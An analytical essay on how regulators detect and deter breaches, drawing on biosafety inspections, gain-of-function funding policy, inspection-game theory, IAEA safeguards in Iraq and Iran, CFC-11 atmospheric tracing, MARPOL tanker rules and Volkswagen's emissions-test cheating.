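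This suggests that many exposures happen before anybody knows a dangerous microbe is present, in places that select agent inspectors never visit. It does not prove that registered laboratories are safer, because there are far more hospital laboratories than registered ones and nobody has counted the samples each group handles.

Inspectors also miss undeclared sites, where people do regulated work without informing them. Sometimes even a site's owners don't know what they have. In 2014, as Zimmer recounts, a government scientist found decades-old vials of smallpox at NIH. The vials were not on an inventory, so no inventory check could have caught them.

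In December 2022 a city official in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside she found an unlicensed laboratory belonging to a company that sold medical test kits, with about a thousand mice and large numbers of vials, some labelled with the names of infectious diseases. CDC concluded from what it saw that there were no select agents, but it did not test the samples, and a congressional committee later criticised it for this. The authorities destroyed the material, so the vials' contents will remain uncertain. Federal prosecutors charged the man who ran the business with offences involving the test kits and with lying to officials. The laboratory, which had no federal grant to lose and had never registered with the select agent programme, was discovered through the enforcement of building rules.

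### Losing a grant as a penalty

Threatening to withdraw research money can be very effective against people who need it. The best-known early case involved Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles. In July 1980 he gave an experimental gene treatment to two patients with a severe inherited blood disease, one in Jerusalem and one in Naples. He did so without the approval of his university's review committee, which rejected his application that same month.

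NIH investigated and concluded in 1981 that Cline had broken both its rules on human subjects and the NIH Guidelines. He lost federal grants, and NIH attached special conditions to his future applications. He had to step down as head of his division but kept his professorship.

The patients were outside the United States, but the penalty still affected Cline because his career at home depended on NIH. A funding agency can also penalize breaches more easily than a prosecutor can, because it does not have to prove a crime to a jury and already knows who its grant holders are. The penalty F in the deterrence inequality is large for anyone who hopes to continue doing publicly funded science.

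By the same reasoning, companies that live on sales or private investment, as the Reedley business did, and scientists about to retire have little to fear, because their F is close to zero. For a big university, F may be too large to be credible. Cutting off all of its grants over one laboratory's mistake would stop hundreds of unrelated projects, including clinical trials, and administrators know that NIH would be reluctant to do it. Penalties aimed at one researcher or one project are smaller but more credible.

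### The 2025 executive order and its replacement policy

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which restricted federal funding for some "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give a microbe new properties. The order targeted work that could make a microbe more harmful or contagious. It ended federal funding for such work in countries of concern, such as China, and suspended funding elsewhere until the government had a new policy. NIH issued its first notice on carrying out the order two days later (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

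The order called for the new policy within 120 days, but it took more than fourteen months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, turns the suspension into a permanent ban on federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research. It applies to any microbe or toxin that meets its definition rather than to a fixed list. Projects that might meet the definition can receive money only after a new independent body has reviewed them.

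The policy relies heavily on researchers' own declarations. Before applying for a grant, a scientist must state in writing whether the project falls under the definition, and a designated official at the institution must certify the application. Each year the review body may randomly audit up to 25% of the negative declarations. Like random inspections, these audits could show how often people wrongly declare that a rule does not apply to them. But an auditor who reads only the paperwork will not discover that the actual experiment differs from the one proposed.

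If a project unexpectedly turns into dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. If the change is not recognised or reported, both the scientist and the institution can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Punishing a failure to recognise the danger gives researchers a reason to look for it. It also makes penalties depend heavily on the definition of such research, which several experts find unclear.

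Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research could prove too lax or too strict in practice. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, quotes him along with harsher critics. It reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If scientists can't tell in advance which experiments the policy forbids, cautious ones will drop harmless work, while others who break the rules will be able to say they were unclear.

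As of October 2026, the policy is in place, but the guidance and review system needed to carry it out are not ready. The policy gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to publish detailed guidance. Some commentaries, including Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, give the deadline as 120 days, or mid-November. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance is published and the review system exists.

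Like the sanction in the Cline case, the policy depends on federal funding. An institution that takes federal life sciences money must report its privately funded gain-of-function work every year. An institution that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, and is warned that refusing may count against it if it ever applies for federal funding. According to the policy, stopping all gain-of-function research in the United States would require new legislation.

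### Daily work and personal risk

Laboratories are harder to regulate than spacecraft. A Mars lander has one launch date, so an officer can insist on a last round of tests before it leaves. A laboratory has no such moment for a final check, because its safety depends on thousands of small acts, and passing an inspection in March reveals little about how people work in November. The field is also too large for all its specialists to know one another. The 230 registered organisations are only a small part of it, and most of the 8,902 people with access to select agents will never meet another laboratory's safety inspector or sit on the committee that writes the rules.

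Laboratory workers have a motive to follow the rules that most spacecraft engineers lack, because they may be the first to fall ill after a breach. In the deterrence inequality, this risk is part of s, the actor's own loss from a breach. It probably explains more of the careful conduct at the highest containment levels than the threat of a fine does.

But that motive works only when workers know about the danger and face it themselves. The CDC staff who skipped the proper confirmation put at risk both themselves and the colleagues who received the anthrax, who thought it was dead. Most of the people who needed health checks in 2024 worked for laboratories that had not expected to encounter a select agent. The danger at Pirbright was to other people's cattle.

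## How likely must detection be to deter?

The average laboratory in the American select agent programme goes more than a year between inspections, which may still be often enough to deter breaches. By the deterrence inequality, a laboratory that fears only the penalty has no reason to cheat once the probability of detection exceeds c/F, where c is the saving from cheating and F is the penalty. If c is 1 and F is 10, the threshold is 10%. Inspecting 10% of the time is then enough if every inspection exposes the breach, but inspectors who miss half of all breaches have to inspect twice as often.

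### Why inspectors should be unpredictable

A regulator can't simply fix the rate at 10%, because inspections cost money and inspectors respond to what they expect to find. Game theorists call this problem the inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field from its start in arms control in the 1960s to its later use in auditing and environmental monitoring.

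If an inspector always inspects, the laboratory will always comply, so every visit wastes money and she would do better not to inspect. But if she never inspects, the laboratory will cheat, and she should inspect after all. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, because the other side's best response would give it a reason to change. The only stable outcome is for each to choose at random, at rates that leave the other with nothing to gain by switching.

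*A quantum extension to inspection game* (2015) describes a version in which an employer pays a worker's wage unless he catches the worker shirking. Suppose the wage is 100, the worker values the effort he saves by shirking at 10, and an inspection costs the employer 5. The employer then inspects 10% of the time and the worker shirks 5% of the time. At those rates, the worker averages 90 whether he works or shirks, and each inspection has a 5% chance of saving the employer 100, so its average saving equals its cost.

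How often the worker shirks depends on the cost of inspections, and how often the employer inspects depends on how unpleasant the work is. If the work became twice as unpleasant, the employer would inspect twice as often, but the worker would shirk no more. Halving the cost of inspections would halve shirking without changing how often the employer inspects. If a regulator gains nothing from fines, heavier fines let it inspect less often but don't reduce the number of breaches. These results assume that both sides calculate well and know what the other stands to gain or lose, which few real inspectors or laboratories do.

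*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that an inspector does better if she can commit in advance to inspecting at random, with odds that the other side can verify. In the model, the other side then complies as long as she has inspections left, even though she inspects no more often than she would without the commitment. The commitment works because it stops her from skipping an inspection when she expects to find nothing.

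An inspector can no longer deter breaches once she has used all her inspections. Suppose she has one inspection to use over two years, and the laboratory can see whether she has used it. The laboratory saves 1 if it breaks the rules undetected and loses 9 if she catches it (a fine of 10 minus the saving of 1). If she inspects in the first year, the laboratory can safely break the rules in the second, but if she waits, it has to comply in the second year because she is certain to inspect.

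Under von Stengel's formula, the inspector should visit in the first year with a probability of only 1 in 11. If the laboratory cheats that year, it has a 10 in 11 chance of gaining 1 and a 1 in 11 chance of losing 9, for an average gain of 1/11. Its average gain is the same if it waits in the hope that she will use up her inspection early, so it has no reason to cheat in the first year. The inspection deters only while it is unused, so regulators have good reason not to reveal how many visits they have left.

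### How many items to check

An inspector seldom has time to check every container in a store of 1,000 sealed containers. Suppose someone has tampered with 10 of them and she checks 100 at random. She has a 90% chance of missing each of the 10, so her chance of missing them all is roughly 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35%. She needs to find only one to show that something is wrong, and her chance of finding at least one is about 65%.

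The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a simple formula to plan its samples, which the IAEA (2022) gives in its *Safeguards Glossary*:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up.

Here N is the number of items, D is the number with something missing, β is the acceptable chance of detecting none of those, and n is the number to check. If 10 of 1,000 items have something missing and β is 5%, inspectors have to check 259 items for a 95% chance of detection. The agency's common detection levels of 20, 50 and 90% are lower and would take 23, 67 and 206 checks. A 20% chance of detection is enough only against a violator who expects to lose, if caught, at least five times what it stands to gain.

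The result depends heavily on D. If a violator needs only one container, inspectors have to check 950 of the 1,000 for a 95% chance of finding it. A violator could also take half the contents of 20 containers instead of emptying ten. Inspectors would then need to check only 140, but they would have to measure how much material each container held, rather than quickly test whether it held any. Poor instruments also reduce the chance of detection. If ten containers are defective and an instrument recognises a defective one only half the time, 259 checks give about a 75% chance of detection instead of 95%.

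This arithmetic applies only to containers the inspector knows about. She could check all 1,000 and still have no chance of finding material in an undeclared warehouse. A violator who can choose between a declared site and a secret one will prefer the secret one, so better sampling may change where the breach happens without preventing it.

### What nuclear inspectors try to detect

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The main method is accounting. An operator divides its plant into areas, measures what enters and leaves each one, and periodically takes stock of what is there. The IAEA then checks the books against its own measurements. The discrepancy for a given period is

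material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Measurements are never exact, so a plant's material balance will rarely be exactly zero, even when nothing has been taken. Suppose a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakes, and the measurement error in its balance has a standard deviation of 1%, or 8 kg. If the agency raises an alarm only when at least 16 kg appears to be missing, a thief who takes 8 kg will set it off only about 16% of the time. An alarm at 8 kg would catch the thief half the time, but it would also go off about 16% of the time when nothing had been taken. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which can show that someone opened a container or moved it between stocktakes.

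A "significant quantity" is the IAEA's term for the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. It allows for losses during manufacture, so it is more than the minimum needed for an explosion. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. The 2001 edition of its glossary used these times to set goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion.

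| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, separated from spent fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

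Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The goals applied to states where the agency had not ruled out secret nuclear activities, and it could accept longer times elsewhere. But the one-month goal is longer than the week or so that a well-prepared state would need to make the parts if it started with metal. An inspection could therefore meet the goal and still come after the parts were made.

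The IAEA did not derive its detection levels from c/F, because nobody knows how much a government values a bomb or fears being caught. The agency calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" but expects it to increase with the agency's ability to detect diversion. That is a sensible assumption for declared material. According to Shorouk News (2026), an Egyptian outlet, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 sites in 2025, or about ten days per site.

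### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards. Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared reactor fuel in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had spent years trying to enrich uranium in secret. It had relied mainly on large electromagnetic machines, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries driving away with the equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

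Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, close to buildings that the inspectors visited. The inspectors missed it because routine inspections gave them access only to agreed points in declared facilities, not because they sampled badly. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed grounds for the request and the state's consent.

Iraq also showed why the speed of detection matters. After it invaded Kuwait in 1990, its scientists began a crash programme to extract enriched uranium from the declared reactor fuel and make a bomb before inspectors noticed. The war interrupted them, and the IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995. The agency had counted this material correctly, but accurate records would have helped only if the next inspection came in time.

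In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplementary agreement. States that accept it have to report much more, including uranium mines, some research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can compare these reports with each other and with trade records and satellite images. A state hiding an enrichment plant therefore has to keep a longer and more complicated false account consistent.

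The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access", which lets them selectively visit any building on a nuclear site to check for undeclared material. They can also go to other places to resolve a question or inconsistency, and take swabs there that may reveal traces of enrichment. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting.

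These powers would have helped at Tuwaitha, where inspectors could have asked to see the neighbouring buildings. They would have helped less with Iraq's main electromagnetic plant, which was elsewhere, because someone would first have needed a reason to suspect it. The protocol also forbids the agency to verify the extra declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and the host can restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets. The protocol raises the probability of detecting a secret site above zero, but nobody can calculate by how much, because there is no list of secret sites to sample from.

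### Iran without inspections

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, but inspectors kept visiting its declared sites until June 2025. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published what it describes as the text of an IAEA report of 13 November 2026, which gives this order of events. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by not cooperating fully over undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its checks when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

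The war interrupted the inspections, and Iran then kept most of them from resuming. By November 2025 the IAEA had carried out about a dozen inspections, but none at the bombed sites of Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, according to TRT World's *IAEA: Iran must 'seriously improve' nuclear cooperation*. An agreement signed in Cairo that September was supposed to reopen the remaining sites, but Iran declared it void in November.

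A second war began in February 2026. In June the two presidents signed a memorandum under which the IAEA would supervise the dilution of Iran's enriched uranium. KBC's *UN nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran sites* reports that the American government said Iran had agreed to inspections, while an Iranian minister said access to the damaged sites would have to wait for a final agreement and practical steps to lift sanctions.

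In September the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. As of November 2026, inspectors have access only to the Bushehr power plant. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) quotes the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying that Iran now makes the inspectors' return conditional on a wider political agreement. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said that the agency probably wanted to inspect the damaged sites to judge how well American weapons had worked.

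The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% when the bombing began (CNA, *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile verification*, 2025). That is up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The 2001 detection goal for such material was one month. Grossi said that by November 2026 the agency had been unable to keep track of it for about 18 months.

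A declared plant can be almost as hard to inspect as a secret one. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day before inspectors were due to visit. The bombing prevented the visit, and the agency still cannot confirm exactly where the plant is (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*). Satellites have recorded vehicles near the tunnels where Iran stores its 60% enriched uranium, but they can't show what is inside.

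The IAEA says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, which is different from finding that it has. Even if inspectors return tomorrow, they will have trouble telling whether any was diverted. If they find 400 kg of the 441 kg, the rest could be under rubble, in an undisclosed store or being made into a weapon. The agency would have to reconstruct 18 months of movements from Iran's own account and whatever traces remain.

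Iran's refusal is easy to detect, unlike a diversion, and so far the referral and the threat of further penalties have not ended it. This may be because Iran has already suffered sanctions and two wars, which leaves other governments with less to threaten it with. The attacks make Iran a poor guide to how an ordinary state would behave if it shut out inspectors. But the attacks do show that inspectors depend on the cooperation of the government they are checking, which can end for reasons that have little to do with the inspections.

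### The CFC-11 emissions

Some breaches leave evidence outside the country where they happen. CFC-11, a gas used in making insulating foam, destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing it by 2010, apart from limited exemptions. Governments report their own production, and the treaty has no international factory inspectors. But CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the air, so it spreads around the world and remote stations can measure it. It has no significant natural source, so almost all the gas they measure was manufactured.

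Scientists can work out total emissions by comparing how much of the gas the atmosphere destroys with how much the total falls. In round numbers, suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes and destroys 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, in a year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 60,000 tonnes. The result depends heavily on the rate of destruction. If the atmosphere destroyed only 1.8%, emissions would have been 50,000 tonnes. Some emissions are legal, because old foam keeps leaking for decades.

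In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka and colleagues (2018) reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had fallen only about half as fast after 2012 as before. They estimated that yearly emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in the upper atmosphere could have accounted for at most half of the estimated rise. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north. The most likely explanation was new, unreported production.

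*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced at least 40 to 60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The study used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The concentration at a station jumps when the wind blows from a source, and computer models of the weather can estimate where the air came from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with an uncertainty of 3,000 tonnes.

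The measurements identified a region but not individual factories, so finding the companies responsible still depended on people who could visit or question them. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies, and several told its investigators that they used CFC-11 because it was cheap.

Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average (Montzka and colleagues, 2021, *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*). Park and colleagues (2021) found in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* that emissions there had returned to about 5,000 tonnes a year. China had meanwhile stepped up its inspections and closed some illegal production sites.

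Detection probably helped stop the breach, but Park and colleagues also found that emissions of chemicals associated with making CFC-11 had fallen one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 itself. Production may therefore have started to fall before the finding became public in May 2018. Either way, the producers had had about five years of sales by then. A violator who cares mainly about the next year's profits will not worry much about being discovered five years later.

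This kind of detection works only for a breach that releases something distinctive in large amounts. An escaped virus may leave no trace until somebody falls ill, and training an AI model releases no marker gas. Even CFC-11 could be traced to its source only in some regions. The global stations could detect a rise in emissions from anywhere, because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, but locating the source required frequent measurements downwind. Large parts of South America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia had no suitable station nearby, and Gosan and Hateruma covered western China poorly. Scientists therefore could not say where the rest of the increase came from. If the producers in Shandong had worked in one of those regions instead, scientists would have known that a breach had occurred but not where to look for it.

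## Can a rule be written so that a breach shows?

CFC-11 happened to leave a trace that scientists could follow. Some parts of an activity are much easier to check than others, so rule-makers can choose to regulate those instead of relying on such luck. The best evidence comes from oil tankers. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) compared two rules that applied to the same countries over the same period and both aimed to stop tankers from deliberately discharging oil at sea.

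### Two rules for the same oil

A tanker that has delivered its cargo floats too high to be stable, so it takes on seawater as ballast. Until the 1950s, crews pumped the ballast into some of the empty cargo tanks and washed the others with seawater. The water mixed with the oil clinging to the tank walls, about 0.4% of the cargo, and the captain emptied the mixture into the sea before the next port. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995), a case study for students, puts this residue at 400 tons for one voyage of an average tanker. The whole fleet was discharging a million tons or more a year.

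MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, limits discharges of oily water in three ways. It also requires tankers to carry equipment that prevents much of this water from forming.

| Rule | Who can detect a breach | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| No visible oil within 50 miles of a coast or in specially protected areas | Patrol aircraft and ships | Courts of the country that detects it |
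| Elsewhere, no more than 60 litres of oil per mile | Patrol aircraft and ships | Courts of the flag state, where the ship is registered |
| No more than 1/15,000 of cargo capacity on any ballast voyage | Inspectors at the port where the ship next loads oil | Courts of the port's country or the flag state |
| Required equipment on board | Inspectors during construction or in any port | Any port's country, which can prosecute or detain the ship |

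The limit for the whole voyage is by far the strictest. At 60 litres a mile, a captain could discharge all 400 tons in a little under 8,000 miles, but the voyage limit allows a tanker with a capacity of 100,000 tons to discharge less than 7 tons. To meet it, the crew lets the oil float to the top of the dirty water, carefully pumps out the cleaner water below, and keeps the rest on board.

Breaches of the discharge limits are hard to prove. The crew of a patrol aircraft can see a slick by day, but they have to link it to a ship, and they can hardly tell 50 litres a mile from 100 by looking. An inspector can check the voyage limit when a tanker arrives to load. If its tanks are clean, the inspector can infer that the crew dumped the oil on the way. But only countries that export oil could make this check, and they had little reason to, because the oil usually ended up on other countries' beaches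 and they wanted tankers to load quickly.

The equipment rule covers two systems. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with jets of the crude oil they carry, which dissolves the residue so that the crew can pump it ashore. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both.

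### Why owners obeyed the more expensive rule

By 1991, 94% of the tankers built before 1980 had one of the two systems, 98% of those built between 1980 and 1982 had segregated tanks, and 98% of the later ships had both systems. Nobody could produce a similar count for discharges, but oil companies' own surveys in the 1970s found that the average discharge was well above the voyage limit. Mitchell concludes that the equipment rule produced "dramatically higher levels of compliance".

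If cost alone had decided the matter, owners would have handled the waste carefully and not fitted segregated tanks. Segregated tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. Over 200 ballast voyages in a tanker's life, that comes to about $26,500 a voyage, before interest. Careful handling of the waste could save $17,000 a voyage in oil that the crew would otherwise throw away.

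However, that saving went to whoever owned the oil. Oil companies supported the voyage limit partly because it would make independent shipowners conserve the companies' cargo. An independent owner carrying someone else's oil did the extra work but received little of the benefit. A rule can therefore save money overall even when the people who must follow it have a reason to break it.

An owner who wanted to leave out the segregated tanks needed others to cooperate. A shipyard had to agree to build a tanker that broke the rules, although it could charge more for one that followed them. A classification society, a private organisation that surveys ships and certifies their condition, had to approve the design. Insurers normally expect a ship to have such a society's approval, and owners have few insurers to choose from. According to IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Ship-source Oil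 Pollution in the Marine Environment* (2021), thirteen mutual insurers, known as P&I clubs, provided liability cover for about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

MARPOL also lets ports enforce its equipment rules. Tankers of 150 gross tons or more on voyages between member countries must pass a survey and carry a pollution prevention certificate. According to a U.S. Coast Guard circular, new ships had to have one by October 1983 and older ships a year later. An inspector can compare the certificate with the ship. If equipment is missing, the port can hold the ship without waiting for a court, and an idle tanker loses money every day. In the deterrence inequality, p is close to 1 because inspectors at every port have a chance to notice a missing tank. F is also large because a tanker that cannot enter major ports is worth little.

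The equipment rule also required far fewer decisions. An owner decided once, at the shipyard, whether to have segregated tanks, whereas a captain had to decide what to do with the waste on every voyage.

All this required little from the International Maritime Organization, the UN body responsible for MARPOL. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai, 2002) reports that its secretariat had only twice done more with national reports than copy and circulate them. *Heterogeneities at Two Levels* (Mitchell, 1994) argues that success depended on rules that took advantage of existing differences in what states and companies wanted. For example, the power to detain ships let a country that cared about oil pollution act against a foreign tanker whose flag state did not care.

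### Other explanations for the difference

Less oil travelled by sea after the price rises of the 1970s, which would have reduced pollution even without any rules. But the fall in demand does not explain why owners installed particular tanks, because it left many tankers without work and owners with less money to spend on equipment that earned them nothing.

Higher oil prices are a better explanation for crude oil washing, because they made the recovered oil more valuable. Barker and Allsop, from BP's shipping company, report in *Crude Oil Washing* (1981) that very large tankers adopted the method to spend less time washing tanks with water. It also left much less oil on board and prevented sludge from building up. Many owners might therefore have installed it without the rule. The figures for segregated tanks are much better evidence that the rule changed behaviour.

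Newer ships are easier to equip, so compliance across the whole fleet would have risen as owners scrapped old tankers. Mitchell's figures largely avoid this problem because they group ships by when they were built. The 94% for older ships still needs some caution, because their owners could choose the cheaper system and the count leaves out any who scrapped a tanker to avoid refitting it.

American pressure is the most serious rival explanation. Mitchell's *Intentional Oil Pollution* (1993) describes how leadership passed from Britain to the United States, which cared much more about the problem and had far more influence. Before the international rule existed, the U.S. Coast Guard had assessed a plan to require segregated ballast on large new foreign tankers using American ports. The United States then proposed double hulls, which cost even more, and other countries accepted segregated ballast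 largely to avoid them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Crude Oil Washing (COW) System on Tank Vessels* still bars certain foreign tankers from American waters unless they carry an approved or internationally standard washing manual.

This pressure explains much of why the equipment rule exists, and probably some of why owners obeyed it. But the United States also wanted captains to obey the discharge limits, and had much less success. An inspector in Texas could turn away a tanker without the right tanks, but could not find out what a tanker had discharged off West Africa. American pressure and a rule whose breaches were easy to see seem to have worked together. The case does not show that such a rule would do as well without a powerful country willing to close its ports.

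Mitchell wrote in 1994 that the difference in compliance "clearly can be attributed" to the design of the two rules, which is a little too strong given the part the United States played. In *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, a later paper on comparing treaties, Mitchell (2006) warns that the problem itself influences both which rules states write and how people respond to them. For example, a limited number of factories made the chemicals that destroy ozone, while millions of people could trade in endangered species. This affected both how easy the rules were to enforce and what enforcement states agreed to. The tanker comparison largely avoids this difficulty because both rules covered the same ships. But states could write an equipment rule only because tankers are large, expensive and built in shipyards that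 surveyors can visit, and a similar rule would be much harder to apply to parrot smuggling.

### Equipment that nobody uses

Segregated tanks keep oil out of the ballast without further effort from the crew, but other equipment works only if somebody runs it. Oily water also collects in a ship's engine room, and ships carry separators to clean it before discharge. The crew has to maintain the separator and replace its filters. Some crews have instead fitted a pipe that bypasses the separator, then removed the pipe before reaching port. An inspector who checks only that the ship has a separator would miss this, and prosecutors often learn of it from crew members.

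Port inspectors can test equipment, but a fault is weak evidence of a breach because machines break down on well-run ships too. RISK4SEA's *PSC Guidelines for MARPOL Annex I*, a copy of guidance for port inspectors, advises them to inform the flag state of certain malfunctions, but not to detain a ship for the malfunction alone unless it poses an unreasonable threat to the sea. This is fair to honest crews, but it means that a crew that neglects a machine runs less risk than an owner who never installed one.

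### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A test shows how a machine behaves during the test. Regulators traditionally measured a car's emissions in a laboratory, where a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds with the car's wheels on rollers. The fixed pattern makes it easy to compare cars fairly, but it means manufacturers also know exactly what the car will have to do.

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests with software in diesel cars it sold in the United States from the 2009 model year. The software could recognise a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the controls on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog, at full strength during a test and made them less effective on the road.

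The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on American roads. European diesels were known to be dirtier on the road than in the laboratory, and the Council expected the American versions to be cleaner because American limits were stricter. It was not looking for fraud. The researchers put portable instruments in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW, and drove them mostly in California. Both Volkswagens had passed the laboratory test, but the researchers reported in 2014 that on the road the Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

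California's air regulator began its own investigation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, but the regulator found that emissions were still too high. California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve the 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015 and said about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

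The company agreed in 2016 to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle claims over about 475,000 American cars, most of it to buy back the cars and compensate their owners. That is about $31,000 per car, more than many of them had cost new. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. By 2020 the scandal had cost it more than €30 billion worldwide.

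Repeating a laboratory test is very unlikely to expose software that recognises the test. Regulators could have tested every Volkswagen Jetta in the country this way and passed them all. More inspections do help with nuclear material, because checking more containers raises the chance of finding one that somebody has emptied.

Cars can also do better in a test without software that detects it. Engineers can tune an engine for the speeds and temperatures used in the test and largely ignore other conditions. In 2014 the same research group compared road measurements of 15 new European diesels and found that they emitted, on average, about seven times the European limit. These measurements could not show how much of the excess came from deliberate cheating and how much from designing for the test. Both expose people nearby to the same pollution, but a law against test-detecting software covers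 only the cheating.

### What visible rules cost

Governments can check at a bottleneck, a point that everyone must pass before the activity starts. A tanker owner needs a certificate, a carmaker needs approval to sell a model, and space agencies check a lander before launch. Volkswagen confessed when regulators withheld approval for its next models, although they had approved the earlier ones through the same process. A bottleneck gives regulators a great deal of power, but they learn only about conduct that they can assess in advance.

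Checking at a bottleneck can also discourage better designs. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the United States required double hulls on new tankers. The International Maritime Organization accepted another layout, the mid-deck tanker, as equally good. American law did not accept it, so an owner who built one could not use it to deliver oil to American ports. A limit on the amount of oil spilled would have left owners free to choose a design, but nobody can check whether a ship meets such a limit until it has an accident.

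Bottlenecks also fail when people can avoid them. The "shadow fleet" of tankers that carry oil, much of it Russian, in defiance of sanctions operates largely outside the system that made the equipment rule work. In May 2026 the shipping magazine Naftika Chronika carried an industry complaint that these ships lack credible insurance and avoid normal inspections. Lloyd's List's *The Daily View* describes Baltic states asking such tankers for proof of insurance, and the problem of how to respond to a blatantly forged certificate. It reports that governments now struggle to tell the worst genuine ship registers from invented ones. Coastal states could still inspect the ships themselves, but many pass without entering port.

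Another approach is to make safe conduct the physical default, as segregated ballast tanks do. The crew would have to go out of its way to put oil in the ballast. This is probably the most reliable arrangement when people are tired, hurried or badly supervised. It is also inflexible, because a careful owner who would have discharged almost nothing still has to pay the $5 million. The tanks take up cargo space, and the owner cannot easily remove them if somebody invents a cheaper method.

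Measuring in normal use is the best way to catch conduct that changes under test. Since 2017 the European Union has required new car models to pass a test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. Traffic, hills and weather make road results less consistent, so regulators need a margin for error. At first, a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road and still pass, though this was a great improvement on seven times. Road tests also work only if the car gives off something an instrument can measure, and they can reveal little about a failure that happens once in ten thousand journeys.

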